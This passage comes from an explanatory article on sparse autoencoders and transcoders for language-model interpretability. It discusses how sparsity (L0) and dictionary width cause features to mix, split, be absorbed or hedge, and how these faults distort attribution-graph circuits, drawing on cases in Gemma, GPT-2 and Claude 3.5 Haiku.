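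L0 is an average, and the right threshold for activity could differ between features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a sign of this on layer 12 of Gemma, where they plotted how far training activations extended along each feature's writing direction. They expected heavy mixing to spread these values out, since a mixed feature overlaps a little with many unrelated inputs.

At L0s of 10 and 2,000, the values formed a wide hump around zero. The hump was much narrower at 200 and narrower still at 750, but at 750 a second hump appeared at values above 10. The pair suspect that at this level some features had become cleaner while others had become more mixed, which would make 750 too low for some features and too high for others. That reading of the plot is reasonable, but they had no independent way to tell which of Gemma's features were clean.

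The comparison between JumpReLU, which has a separate threshold for each feature, and BatchTopK, which has a single global one, supports the same conclusion. The two behaved alike at low L0, but at high L0 JumpReLU's decoder similarity rose much less and its probing scores were much better. Its thresholds also became more varied as L0 increased. In the 50-feature model, a wide range of JumpReLU penalties had produced an L0 close to the true 11, even though no one set L0 directly. Separate thresholds may therefore make the exact average L0 less important, at least when it is too high, but they don't protect against an L0 that is too low.

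Like BatchTopK, *SoftSAE* (2026) lets the number of active features vary between inputs, but it also learns how many each input needs. This number rises with the complexity of the text or image. Such a method still has an average L0, but simple and complicated tokens don't have to share the same limit.

Methods that choose the number of active features automatically can also settle far from the usual range. Top-AFA adds features to each input until their combined size is close to that of the activation, assuming that true features are almost perpendicular. In *ClasSAE* (2026), it reached an L0 of about 1,184, while the researchers had set the other methods to about 380. It explained 99.1% of the variance, compared with 98.6% for JumpReLU at the lower L0. That small gain in reconstruction doesn't show which method has better features.

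All of this assumes that there are true features to count. *Sparse but Wrong* assumes that each feature is a single direction that is either on or off, which is true by design in its constructed models. Some concepts in language models seem to be arranged differently. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite work that found circular arrangements, which no single direction can capture. A dictionary might need several features to cover one circle, and the number active at a time would then depend on how finely the dictionary divides it. Such a concept would have no true L0, although a very low limit on active features could still cause mixing elsewhere.

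The sweeps also used only SAEs, whereas the attribution graphs described earlier use transcoders. Training should push transcoders to mix features in a similar way, but they reconstruct different vectors, so an L0 of 200 for an SAE on one layer of Gemma can't serve as a target for a transcoder, even on the same model.

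## How do sparsity and width make features split or be absorbed?

Pressure to keep few features active can make a general feature miss some of the cases it should detect, even when the reconstruction is perfect. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined a feature in a dictionary for Gemma-2-2b that seemed to detect words starting with S. It was active on most such words but not on "short", where a feature for that word carried the first-letter information instead. They called this effect "feature absorption" and found it in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

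Absorption usually involves a hierarchy, in which a specific feature never appears without a general one, whereas the mixing described earlier needs only a correlation between true features. For example, every "short" is also a word that starts with S. The effects of L0 and width on absorption are easy to confuse. A low L0 encourages absorption, while extra width makes it possible by giving specific concepts their own features.

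### Telling the faults apart

In feature splitting, one dictionary has a general feature, such as "punctuation mark", and another has separate features for commas, full stops and question marks instead. In one Gemma dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found a feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Both are easy to describe, and together they cover what a single "starts with L" feature would.

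In absorption, the general feature survives but has exceptions. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, followed one case through dictionaries of increasing width for a small model trained on children's stories. The 300-feature dictionary has a feature for female words, which responds to "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In the 1,000-feature dictionary, the closest match does not respond to "Lily" or "Sue", which have their own features. Someone who looked only at the words that activate it most strongly would still label it "female words" and wrongly assume that it covers those two names.

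Comparing a feature's reading and writing directions helps distinguish absorption from mixing. A mixed feature tends to read and write along the same blended direction. In absorption, the general feature writes along the correct direction but reads along that direction minus the specific feature's. The specific feature reads along the correct direction but writes along a blend of the two. Other things can also make the reading and writing directions differ, so a difference suggests absorption but doesn't prove it.

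Bussmann and colleagues describe a related fault called composition, in which one feature for "red triangle" replaces separate features for "red" and "triangle". The dictionary again needs fewer active features, although no hierarchy is involved.

The word "absorption" has several meanings in this literature. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three in *HiPACE*: whether the best dictionary contains only the general feature, whether a specific feature is active on a particular input, and whether a feature is active on every example of its concept. Here the word has the third meaning, the one Chanin and colleagues measure, unless the text says otherwise.

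### An example in numbers

Suppose 10% of tokens start with S and 1% are the word "short". The true features for these properties have perpendicular directions, $f_S$ and $f_{short}$, and each has an activation of 1 on every token with its property. If the dictionary has a correct feature for each, they add 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 to its L0.

Now suppose the "short" feature writes along $f_S + f_{short}$ and the "starts with S" feature reads along $f_S - f_{short}$. On the word "short", the "starts with S" feature's pre-activation is 1 − 1 = 0, so it doesn't activate. The "short" feature writes both directions by itself, and the reconstruction is still perfect. The "starts with S" feature is now active on 9% of tokens and the "short" feature on 1%, so L0 falls to 0.10.

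An L1 penalty, which adds up the activations, also rewards this change. Chanin and colleagues give a formula for intermediate cases. If the "short" feature takes over a share $\delta$ of the S direction, the expected sum of activations is

$$p_{both}(2-\delta) + p_{general},$$

where $p_{both}$ is the chance that both true features are present and $p_{general}$ the chance that only the general one is. Here that gives 0.01 × (2 − δ) + 0.09, or 0.11 − 0.01δ. L1 therefore falls steadily as absorption increases, whereas L0 falls only when the general feature goes completely silent.

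The formula lets the writing direction of "short" grow longer. Many SAEs instead fix every writing direction at length 1, so the "short" feature needs an activation of √2, about 1.41, to write the same vector. This higher activation reduces the saving but doesn't eliminate it.

| | Separate features | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" active on | 10% of tokens | 9% of tokens |
| "Short" active on | 1% of tokens | 1% of tokens |
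| Expected L0 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Expected L1 | 0.110 | 0.100 |
| Expected L1, writing directions of length 1 | 0.110 | 0.104 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Absorption can lower the reconstruction error of a TopK dictionary, even though there is no sparsity penalty to reduce. If the general feature doesn't fire on "short", another feature can take its place among the $k$ active ones.

In this example, a wider dictionary lets absorption save more L0 because more S words can have their own features, and the saving equals the frequency of those features. If they covered 4% of tokens, absorption would reduce L0 by 0.04. If they covered all S words, which make up 10% of tokens, the "starts with S" feature would never be active and would have split completely into separate words. A narrow dictionary has too few features for a complete split, however strong the pressure for sparsity.

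Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism by training an SAE with four learned features on data built from four perpendicular true features. When the true features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one could occur only alongside another, the SAE learned the absorbed solution for that pair and still recovered the other two.

Absorption was often partial under less idealized conditions. In one test, the strength of the general feature varied. The learned general feature had an activation of 1.00 when its true feature appeared alone, but only 0.22 when both true features were present at 1.00. When the true general feature fell to 0.75, the learned one did not activate. The SAE also learned a weaker form of absorption when the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time, so absorption does not require a perfect hierarchy.

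Shi and colleagues point out that the formula only compares solutions within one family, from no absorption to full absorption, so it doesn't prove that the best possible dictionary absorbs features. The trained examples are better evidence that real training produces absorption.

### When sparsity favours the general feature

A penalty on active features doesn't always favour specific ones. Zhang and colleagues worked out when a single general feature is cheaper than separate features for its special cases. Suppose $k$ special cases of "fruit", such as apple and banana, are present at once, and each has its own detail of size $\alpha$. If each active feature costs $\lambda$, separate features cost $\lambda k$ and make no error. One "fruit" feature costs $\lambda$ but misses all the details, for an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The general feature is cheaper when

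$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With $\alpha^2 = 0.5$, the threshold is 1 for two fruits and about 0.67 for four. For one fruit there is no threshold, because a single specific feature adds no more to L0 than the general one and makes no error. This suggests why splitting is common for concepts that exclude each other. A token can't be both a comma and a full stop, so having a separate feature for each doesn't increase L0.

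Zhang and colleagues call the result "parent absorption", although here the general feature absorbs the special cases, the reverse of what happened to "short". On constructed data, their predicted threshold was within 15% of the observed one in all 30 settings when they compared the losses directly. Trained TopK SAEs came close to the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. The only real model tested was Pythia-160m, a small open model, and those tests checked a predicted ordering among families of words, which is weaker evidence than a test of the threshold itself.

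### The first-letter task

To measure absorption in a language model, researchers need a concept they can label correctly for every input, so Chanin and colleagues used spelling. They gave Gemma-2-2b a few examples of words with their first letters and then asked for the first letter of a new word. For each letter, they also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one direction in the model's activations. They used that direction as a stand-in for the true feature.

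The "short" case comes from a dictionary at layer 3 with about 16,000 features and an L0 of 59. Its main S feature had an F1 score of 0.81 at detecting words that start with S. The main feature did not activate on "short", but the "short" feature did. The "short" feature's writing direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main feature's. But its activation was about five times as large as the main feature's usually was, so it contributed about as much of the S direction as the main feature usually did.

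The group then set features to zero on that token, one at a time, and measured the difference between the model's score for the right letter and its average score for the wrong ones. Shi and colleagues report that removing the "short" feature lowered this difference by more than 6, while removing any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the S direction from the "short" feature, removing the rest of the feature had no significant effect. This is strong evidence for absorption in this one feature, because the model depended on the S direction and only the "short" feature supplied it.

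They measure splitting with a classifier that uses a few features at a time. If adding one more feature raises the F1 score for a letter by more than 0.03, they count that feature as another part of a split. To measure absorption, they take words that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of the split features. They count a word as a case of absorption if the feature with the largest effect on the spelling answer exceeds the next largest effect by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly.

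In the public Gemma dictionaries, which have about 16,000 and 65,000 features, the absorption rate was higher at greater width and at lower L0. Splitting was also more frequent at lower L0. Shi and colleagues note that average absorption rates reached about 0.35.

These rates are probably too low, because the measure doesn't count cases where several features share the absorbed direction or where the general feature is still weakly active. But the researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, and nobody has estimated how many of the counted cases are false positives. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma, because by then attention has moved the letter information to another token. All this evidence concerns only spelling, which later work still relies on. *Tree SAE* (2026), for example, uses the same task and the same 0.03 threshold for splitting.

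### Changing L0 and width separately

Public dictionaries often differ in both L0 and width. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for SAEs, largely separates the two by using more than 200 dictionaries trained on a grid. The grid covers seven training methods, widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000, and target L0s of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. Every dictionary was trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

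They also replaced the yes-or-no count with a share. For each word, let $a_i$ be the activation of feature $i$, $d_i$ its writing direction and $p$ the probe's direction. With "main" for the letter's own features and "other" for those that make up the shortfall,

$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{other}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in \text{other}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}.$$

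A word's score is zero if the main features account for the whole letter direction. If the main features contribute 0.5 and other features contribute 1.5, the score is 0.75. The overall score is the average across words.

*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) explains the score with a simpler case. If the main S feature is inactive on three words in ten and other features cover them, the score is 30%. The score would also be 30% for a very different fault, in which the main feature is active on all ten words but supplies only 70% of the S direction each time. The new score works at every layer and detects partial absorption, but its default settings count any other feature with a positive contribution, so small accidental overlaps can raise it.

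Absorption fell as L0 rose. It increased with width for every training method, though only slightly for Matryoshka. Both trends agree with the original study, so they don't seem to be specific to one measure. But the width result is an average over dictionaries with an L0 between 40 and 200, and methods with a sparsity penalty didn't hit their L0 targets exactly. Wider dictionaries received the same number of training tokens as narrow ones, so less complete training could explain some of their extra absorption.

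### More active features don't improve everything

Lower absorption at a high L0 doesn't mean that the features are better, because both absorption measures use only words that start with the letter. A feature active on half the vocabulary could miss few words that start with S and still be a very poor S detector.

Chanin and colleagues saw this tradeoff in the first-letter task. At low L0, the features for a letter were rarely active on words that started with other letters, but they were inactive on many words that started with that letter. At high L0, they were active on most of the right words but also on many wrong ones. The F1 score, which penalizes both kinds of error, was highest at an L0 of about 25–50 in layers 0 to 12 and about 50–100 in layers 13 to 25. The best L0 also varied by letter, and the group warned against inferring a general optimum from these curves.

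Those peaks are well below the L0 of about 200 where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the best probing performance. The dictionaries and tasks differ, but the number of features used may matter too. The first-letter score uses a single feature for each letter, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests on layer 12 let a classifier combine 16. A concept spread over several features would score badly when only one is used but could score well when 16 are combined.

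SAEBench covers more kinds of quality, and they don't improve together.

| What SAEBench measures | Where performance tends to be best |
|---|---|
| Ease of describing features in words | Often low L0 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | Often moderate L0 |
| Removing a misleading association from a classifier | Often moderate L0 |
| Avoiding absorption | High L0 |
| Reconstruction | High L0 |
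| Changing one attribute of an entity without changing others | L0 above 400 |
| Removing one class's features without harming other classes | L0 above 400 |

One exception in the table is that wide ReLU dictionaries with an L0 above 200 scored best at detecting a concept from one feature, although ReLU did worst on many other tests. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50–150 as a compromise between uses that favor different L0s. That range is reasonable for someone who cares about all these uses equally, but it doesn't identify the L0 at which the dictionary's features match the model's own.

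Some of these trends are more reliable than others. Chanin reran the SAEBench tests five times on one Gemma dictionary with about 65,000 features. Scores varied by 0.3% or less on two tests, changing one attribute at a time and probing with five features, so a single run of either can detect differences of about 0.01. The two tests that remove the features tied to a misleading association or to one class often need averages over several runs. With 500 features removed, scores on both got worse as the dictionary was trained for longer.

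### Why a narrower dictionary isn't the answer

If width makes absorption possible, a narrower dictionary should reduce it. But *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a different problem with narrow dictionaries. When a true feature has no learned feature of its own, parts of it end up in the learned features for related concepts.

The S example shows the difference. Suppose the dictionary has room for only one of the two features and, for simplicity, uses the same direction for reading and writing and has no biases. If it learns "starts with S" correctly, it makes no error on 9% of tokens and misses the "short" direction on 1%, for an average squared error of 0.0100. If the learned direction turns by an angle $t$ towards "short", the average becomes

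$$0.09\,\sin^2 t + 0.01\,(1 - \sin 2t).$$

This is lowest at about 6 degrees, where the error is 0.0089, so the best single feature is slightly wrong. Turning the feature doesn't change which tokens it is active on, so its L0 stays at 0.10 and a limit on the number of active features doesn't prevent the turn.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found the same pattern when they trained a one-feature SAE on two true features. When the features formed a hierarchy, the learned feature included some of the more specific one, and a stronger L1 penalty didn't prevent this. When the two tended not to occur together, the learned feature included a negative amount of the other feature. When they were positively correlated but not hierarchical, a strong enough penalty could prevent hedging, because a blended feature would be active on extra inputs. When they were independent, the learned feature was correct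 and the bias vector accounted for the other feature's average. This supports the earlier suggestion that biases explain why the sign of the mixing matches the sign of the correlation.

The researchers measured hedging in a language model by adding 64 features to a trained dictionary and training it on another 250 million tokens. They gave the original dictionary the same extra training. If the old features had contained parts of the new ones, they should lose those parts once the new features were added. The researchers then measured how far the old features' writing directions moved along the new ones, beyond what would be expected for random directions.

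In one case, a single feature added to the dictionary came to detect links to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that lost the most of the new feature's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used for these links and others. A feature for a general concept like this should contain parts of a special case that is missing from the dictionary.

Their sweeps on layer 12 of Gemma separate the effects of width and L0 fairly well. With BatchTopK at an L0 of 25, hedging was much more severe at widths of 4,096 and below than in wider dictionaries, though some remained even at 65,536. When they varied L0 from about 5 to 200 at a width of 8,192, a very low L0 seemed to increase hedging with BatchTopK, but much less than a narrow dictionary did.

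That small effect of L0 differs from the result in *Sparse but Wrong*, where a low L0 mixed features badly, probably because the two tests detect different things. Adding 64 features relieves a shortage of width but doesn't allow more features to be active at once, so mixing caused by a low L0 could remain in both versions of the dictionary and go uncounted. The width sweep's results may also include some of that mixing, because its L0 of 25 is far below the roughly 200 suggested for a wider dictionary at the same layer.

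### Matryoshka dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues tried to keep general features without giving up width. Their Matryoshka SAE is one dictionary made of nested parts, like a set of Russian dolls. Each part must reconstruct the activation without help from the features outside it. If $\hat x_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features, training minimises

$$\sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat x_m \rVert^2,$$

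where $M$ is the set of sizes, plus a small term that revives unused features. For Gemma, they used parts of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 features.

Suppose the "starts with S" feature is in the smallest part and the "short" feature is in a larger one. If the general feature doesn't fire on "short", the smallest part misses both directions there, and its squared error on that token rises from 1 to 2. If "short" makes up 1% of tokens, the average error for that part rises from 0.01 to 0.02. Reducing L0 this way now makes reconstruction worse, which it didn't do in the ordinary dictionary.

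Bussmann and colleagues found a large effect on Gemma when they compared their method with an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary trained on the same data, at a width of 65,536 and an L0 of 40.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer. The drop in variance explained is small, and the method preserved the model's predictions about as well as others did, especially at higher L0. However, Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka was best on five of eight measures, especially at an L0 between 40 and 200, but often no better than other methods above 200. Its advantage in removing misleading associations did not appear in Pythia-160m, perhaps because such a small model represents the tested concepts weakly.

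The inner parts of a Matryoshka dictionary are narrow dictionaries, so they hedge. In the example, the smallest part has a "starts with S" feature but no "short" feature, and it can lower its error by turning the "starts with S" feature about 6 degrees towards "short". Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso argue that the Matryoshka method exchanges absorption for hedging. Absorption adds a negative amount of the specific feature to the general feature's reading direction, while hedging adds a positive amount.

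Hedging and absorption have opposite signs, so they can partly cancel. Each part of the dictionary can have its own weight in training. In a constructed model with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner part produced almost perfect features, while a much higher weight caused hedging and a weight of zero caused absorption.

For Gemma, the researchers used five nested parts, ranging from 128 to 32,768 features, and multiplied the weight by a fixed factor at each step from the largest part to the smallest. A factor of 1 gives a standard Matryoshka dictionary, and a factor of 0 gives an ordinary one. Over ten training runs for each setting, a factor of about 0.75, which gives the smallest part a weight of about 0.32, had better results than both of these on sparse probing, feature splitting and the removal of one class's features, while absorption stayed low.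 Scores on one SAEBench test were better with higher factors, which the researchers couldn't explain. They also show that a single weight can't always balance every feature.

### Is splitting an error?

Splitting can be a legitimate change in the level of detail. A dictionary might have one "starts with L" feature or separate features for capital and lowercase L, and Chanin and colleagues consider either useful, depending on the context. Some narrower features may also correspond to distinctions the model makes. Shi and colleagues cite Cunningham and co-workers, who found context-specific versions of an apostrophe feature and interpreted them as finer units of meaning.

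Wider dictionaries add some information. Leask and colleagues took all the features in a larger dictionary that had no close match in a smaller one for the same model, and added them to the smaller one. According to Shi and colleagues, this cut the smaller dictionary's squared error by about 10%. But Leask and colleagues also found, as Bussmann and colleagues report, that after a doubling in width, only about a third of the larger dictionary's features represented new concepts. The rest represented concepts the smaller dictionary already covered, but more sparsely.

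The case against splitting is that the training objective can reward it even when the data have no finer structure. Shi and colleagues describe an example by Makelov and co-workers in which the data come from only two clusters in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features had a lower total of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two features. Makelov and co-workers also found that GPT-2 small's representation of a simple binary property, the position of a name in a sentence, was spread over at least ten features. Each was active on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme. These features look much less like useful detail than the two "L" features do.

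Bussmann and colleagues also object that a model may use "punctuation mark" as a single concept, for example to decide whether to start a new sentence. If the dictionary has features only for commas, full stops and question marks, each of these features includes the direction the model uses, but no feature represents that direction by itself.

Testing whether the narrower features do different things in the model would help settle such cases. The split describes a real distinction if later layers treat capital and lowercase "L" differently, but the general feature is the better unit if they respond only to what the two have in common. Shi and colleagues found no study showing separate roles for the split features in GPT-2 small, so the question is still open for that model.

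Absorption is harder than ordinary splitting to defend as a change in the level of detail, because splitting leaves features that someone can recognise and put back together. After absorption, the general feature has exceptions that its label doesn't mention, and the missing part is inside a feature that seems to be about something else. No information is lost, since the "short" feature also writes the S direction, but its cosine similarity with that direction is 0.12, so few people would notice it.

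The success of Matryoshka training doesn't show what the model's own units are either. Shi and colleagues point out that the nested design imposes a hierarchy in advance, so finding general and specific features in the dictionary doesn't show that the model organises them that way. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the design also keeps early features general but doesn't guarantee that the same useful features will reappear in another training run or at another sparsity level.

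## How do split and absorbed features change a circuit?

Faults in a dictionary carry over into the circuits built from it, and the error nodes don't always show them. In the earlier example of absorption, the "short" feature wrote the S direction as well as its own, and the reconstruction was perfect. A graph built from that dictionary would have the same error nodes as one built from correct features, but it would show a different path to the answer.

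Suppose a later feature reads along the S direction and promotes the answer "S". On the word "sun", it gets an edge of 1 from the "starts with S" feature. On "short", that feature is inactive, so it has no node in the graph, and the edge of 1 comes from the "short" feature instead. Someone comparing the two graphs could conclude that the model spells these words in different ways, although it uses the same direction for both. Switching off the "starts with S" feature on "short" would change nothing, because the feature is already inactive, and this would seem to confirm the wrong conclusion.

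Mixing adds edges that belong to another concept. In the French and poetry example, the blended French feature had a false edge of 0.45 to a feature that responds only to poetry, and the error node cancelled it. Suppose the poetry feature also receives a genuine input of 0.6 from elsewhere in the prompt. Its total input is then 0.6, all from the genuine source. But the usual influence measure takes absolute values, so the edges count as 0.6, 0.45 and 0.45. The measure therefore assigns only 40% of the influence to the genuine source and 30% to the false edge, which may survive pruning.

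### How pruning can delete a split feature

Splitting can divide one node's influence among several. Default pruning keeps only the most influential nodes, up to 80% of the total influence, so a feature can disappear from the circuit if each of its parts has too little influence. For example, six features with 3% of the influence each in one dictionary might replace a general feature that has 18% in another.

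| Node | General feature whole | General feature split |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25%, kept | 25%, kept |
| B | 20%, kept | 20%, kept |
| General feature | 18%, kept | 6 × 3%, all deleted |
| C | 17%, kept | 17%, kept |
| D | 8%, deleted | 8%, kept |
| E | 6%, deleted | 6%, kept |
| F | 4%, deleted | 4%, kept |
| G | 2%, deleted | 2%, deleted |

The third most influential node disappears after the split, and three weaker nodes take its place. A threshold of 95% would bring back five of the six parts. Merging the parts into a supernode would also solve the problem, but researchers normally merge features by hand after pruning the graph.

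This happens within a single graph only if the parts are active together, as the three "digital" features were in the acronym example. Features for commas and full stops are never active on the same token, so whichever one is active has all the influence there. The same loss can still occur when researchers average over prompts. If six features each have 18% of the influence on a different sixth of the prompts, each averages 3% across all prompts.

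A low L0 probably favours splits of this second kind, because they don't increase the number of active features. Splits whose parts are active together seem more likely in a wide dictionary with a higher L0. This is an inference from the training objective that nobody seems to have measured in attribution graphs.

Ameisen and colleagues found a clear case of splitting across prompts. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. No feature was active on all twelve, and features became less general as the dictionary grew. But width and L0 changed together in the Haiku dictionaries, so either could be the cause.

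It can also be hard to tell whether a split comes from the dictionary or the model. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe graphs of how a model finds a rhyme for "bent". The graphs contain features for words that end in "-ent", but also features for "-nt", "-en" and even "-es". The model may combine several imperfect clues, or the transcoder may have split a single clue into several features.

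The next three cases show such effects in more detail. None compares sparsity levels on its task, so any link to L0 is an inference.

| Task | Model | Width | L0 | Compares L0 levels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with E | Gemma 2B | About 16,000 | Not stated | No |
| Greater than | GPT-2 small | 589,824 across 12 layers | 79 | No |
| Addition | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Up to 30 million | 235 at the largest width | No |

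### What a circuit for "starts with E" leaves out

In a small experiment on Gemma 2B, researchers used the first-letter task from the absorption work, but asked only about words that start with E. A typical prompt gave the first letters of "Tartan" and "Mirth" as examples, and the model had to give the first letter of "Elephant". The dictionary was a public SAE for the residual stream at layer 5.

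They also kept that work's score $m$, the logit (the raw score before probabilities) of the right letter minus the average for the wrong ones. If $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, the feature's attribution is

$$a_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}.$$

This estimates how much the feature contributes to choosing E over other letters. Averaged over 5,000 prompts, two features had attributions about ten times as large as any other feature's. The researchers reasoned that a sparse circuit for the task would keep those two and hold every other feature at its average activation.

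On about 20% of prompts, however, the feature with the highest attribution was neither of the two. One example was the token "Env". A circuit chosen by averages would leave out the most important feature for each of these prompts, just as pruning by averages deleted the narrow features above.

The geometry doesn't fit well with absorption, the seemingly obvious explanation, in which an "Env" feature takes over the E direction. An absorbing feature should write partly along the general feature's direction, but the top feature had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with either of the main two in only 6% of the failures. Nearly a quarter of all features in the dictionary exceeded that low threshold, so the substitutes were less aligned with the main features than a random feature would be.

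The researchers suggest that some features may act as back-ups when the main two don't raise the score for E. They also consider a form of absorption in which a feature takes over another's effect on the output, but note that this wouldn't reduce L0, so it is unclear why training would produce it. Another possibility is that later layers compute the spelling from the token's identity. An "Env" feature could then raise the score for E without writing along any E direction at layer 5, and the circuit would omit a real second route through the model.

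The 20% isn't an error rate, because the researchers didn't run the two-feature circuit. That circuit might still answer "E" on many of those prompts, and a main feature could be active there without having the highest attribution. The result shows that an average over thousands of prompts can hide which feature matters most on one in five of them. A dictionary with a different L0 might have a more general E feature, or more exceptions, but we can't tell which from this experiment.

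### "Greater than" in GPT-2

For the second case, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave an account of the same behaviour without using a learned dictionary, in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*. They studied sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 32. They measured the total probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones, which was 81.7% for the full model.

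Researchers found the circuit by changing the last two digits of the start year to 01 along chosen paths through the model and recording how the score changed. A few attention heads carry the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 use it to favour later years. The score was still 72.7% when only this circuit received the real year, but fell to −36.6% when everything except the circuit received it.

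No single neuron in layer 10's MLP does the comparison. Each neuron promotes a fixed pattern of output years, and its activation changes only the strength of that pattern, but the right cutoff depends on the start year. The ten most important neurons together produce a rough version of "greater than". Hanna and colleagues did not rule out that the MLPs work as a lookup table of memorised years.

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, studies the same task with a cross-layer transcoder. Goodfire built one attribution graph, for a prompt about a war that began in 1711, and selected the features with the strongest effect on the ten most likely outputs. It then tested those features on about 100 other start years.

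| Feature | Start years on which it has an effect | End years it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 349410 | Only 11 | Around 11 |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | 10 to about 30 |
| 425104 | No clear dependence | Above 12, and especially above 60 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Low numbers, even when they are wrong |
| 399423 | Odd years | Even numbers |

Some of these features look like special cases in a table, and others are rules of thumb that don't depend on the start year. The parity feature ranked sixth among the features affecting the output "20", although it seems irrelevant to the task. In ordinary text, it is active before the second half of a contrast, such as after "pros and", so it may represent opposites more generally.

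The earlier account describes a few large components that pass on a year and compare it, while Goodfire's graph contains many small features that each cover part of the problem. The two accounts are compatible. A transcoder feature, like a neuron, has a fixed output pattern, so neither can do the whole comparison alone. A description using either one needs several units that respond to different start years, and the dictionary affects how narrow a range of years each unit responds to.

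The choice of prompt also explains some of the narrowness, because every feature in the graph had to be active on 1711. Goodfire suspects that other prompts would reveal similar features for other years, and suggests that combining many prompts might give a cleaner circuit, closer to the earlier one. But averaging over 100 start years would reduce the influence of a feature that works only for the year 11 to about a hundredth, so it could remove narrow features whether or not the model relies on them.

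*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) in a sense averaged across inputs, because it selected features in layer 10 by how much their activations varied across 100 start years. The top features were broader, responding to ranges of years and promoting the years that follow. A handful of them recovered most of the model's performance, while recovering as much with neurons took many more. Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply, because it promoted all years about equally.

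Lindsey and colleagues think the narrow features in Goodfire's graph probably result from the way training rewards sparse transcoders. That is plausible, but the two transcoder studies differ in their dictionaries and in how they chose features, and neither compared circuits for this task at different L0s. The features may also be less narrow than they look. In ordinary text, feature 349410 is active before many numbers under 30, not just after an 11, and Goodfire couldn't explain the mismatch. Goodfire also measured only each feature's direct effect on the output and didn't switch any features off, so its evidence about which features the model needs is weaker than Hanna and colleagues'.

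### Addition with lookup features or a helix

On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues found parallel paths in Haiku that estimate the size of the sum and work out its last digit. In the last-digit path, a lookup feature is active when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5.

Interventions support this account. When the group reversed the activations of the features for a final 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, so only the last digit changed. They found similar families of features in their 18-layer model, but comparing two different models provides little evidence about sparsity.

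Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the way models represent numbers and used no sparse dictionary. In three open models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B), they described the internal vector for a number $a$ as

$$\mathrm{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots\right]^{\top}, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

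The vector combines a straight line with four circles, and the matrix $C$ places them in the residual stream. On the circle with period 10, a number's angle depends only on its last digit. According to the "Clock" account, the model adds numbers by adding their angles. For 36 + 59, the angles are 216 and 324 degrees. They add up to 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180 degrees, where numbers ending in 5 lie. This one rotation rule covers all the cases that would otherwise need separate lookup features.

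Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by replacing GPT-J's own vector for a number with the one given by the fitted helix and measuring how much this restored the logit of the right answer. The helix raised the logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real vector and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. This is good evidence that GPT-J uses the information in the helix. But they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two angles, and the helix for the sum had less effect in Llama than in the other models.

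Lindsey and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures. Training rewards a transcoder for keeping the information in each activation, but not for preserving the relations between different inputs. An attribution graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how the model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

Sparsity only partly explains lookup features. At any L0, a transcoder feature can't detect "the sum is 5" in a single step, because it adds up its inputs and then applies a threshold. If it is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, since the two pairs of sums use the same four inputs and so have the same total pre-activation. Ameisen and colleagues interpret the lookup features as the necessary intermediate step.

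### Do the two accounts compete?

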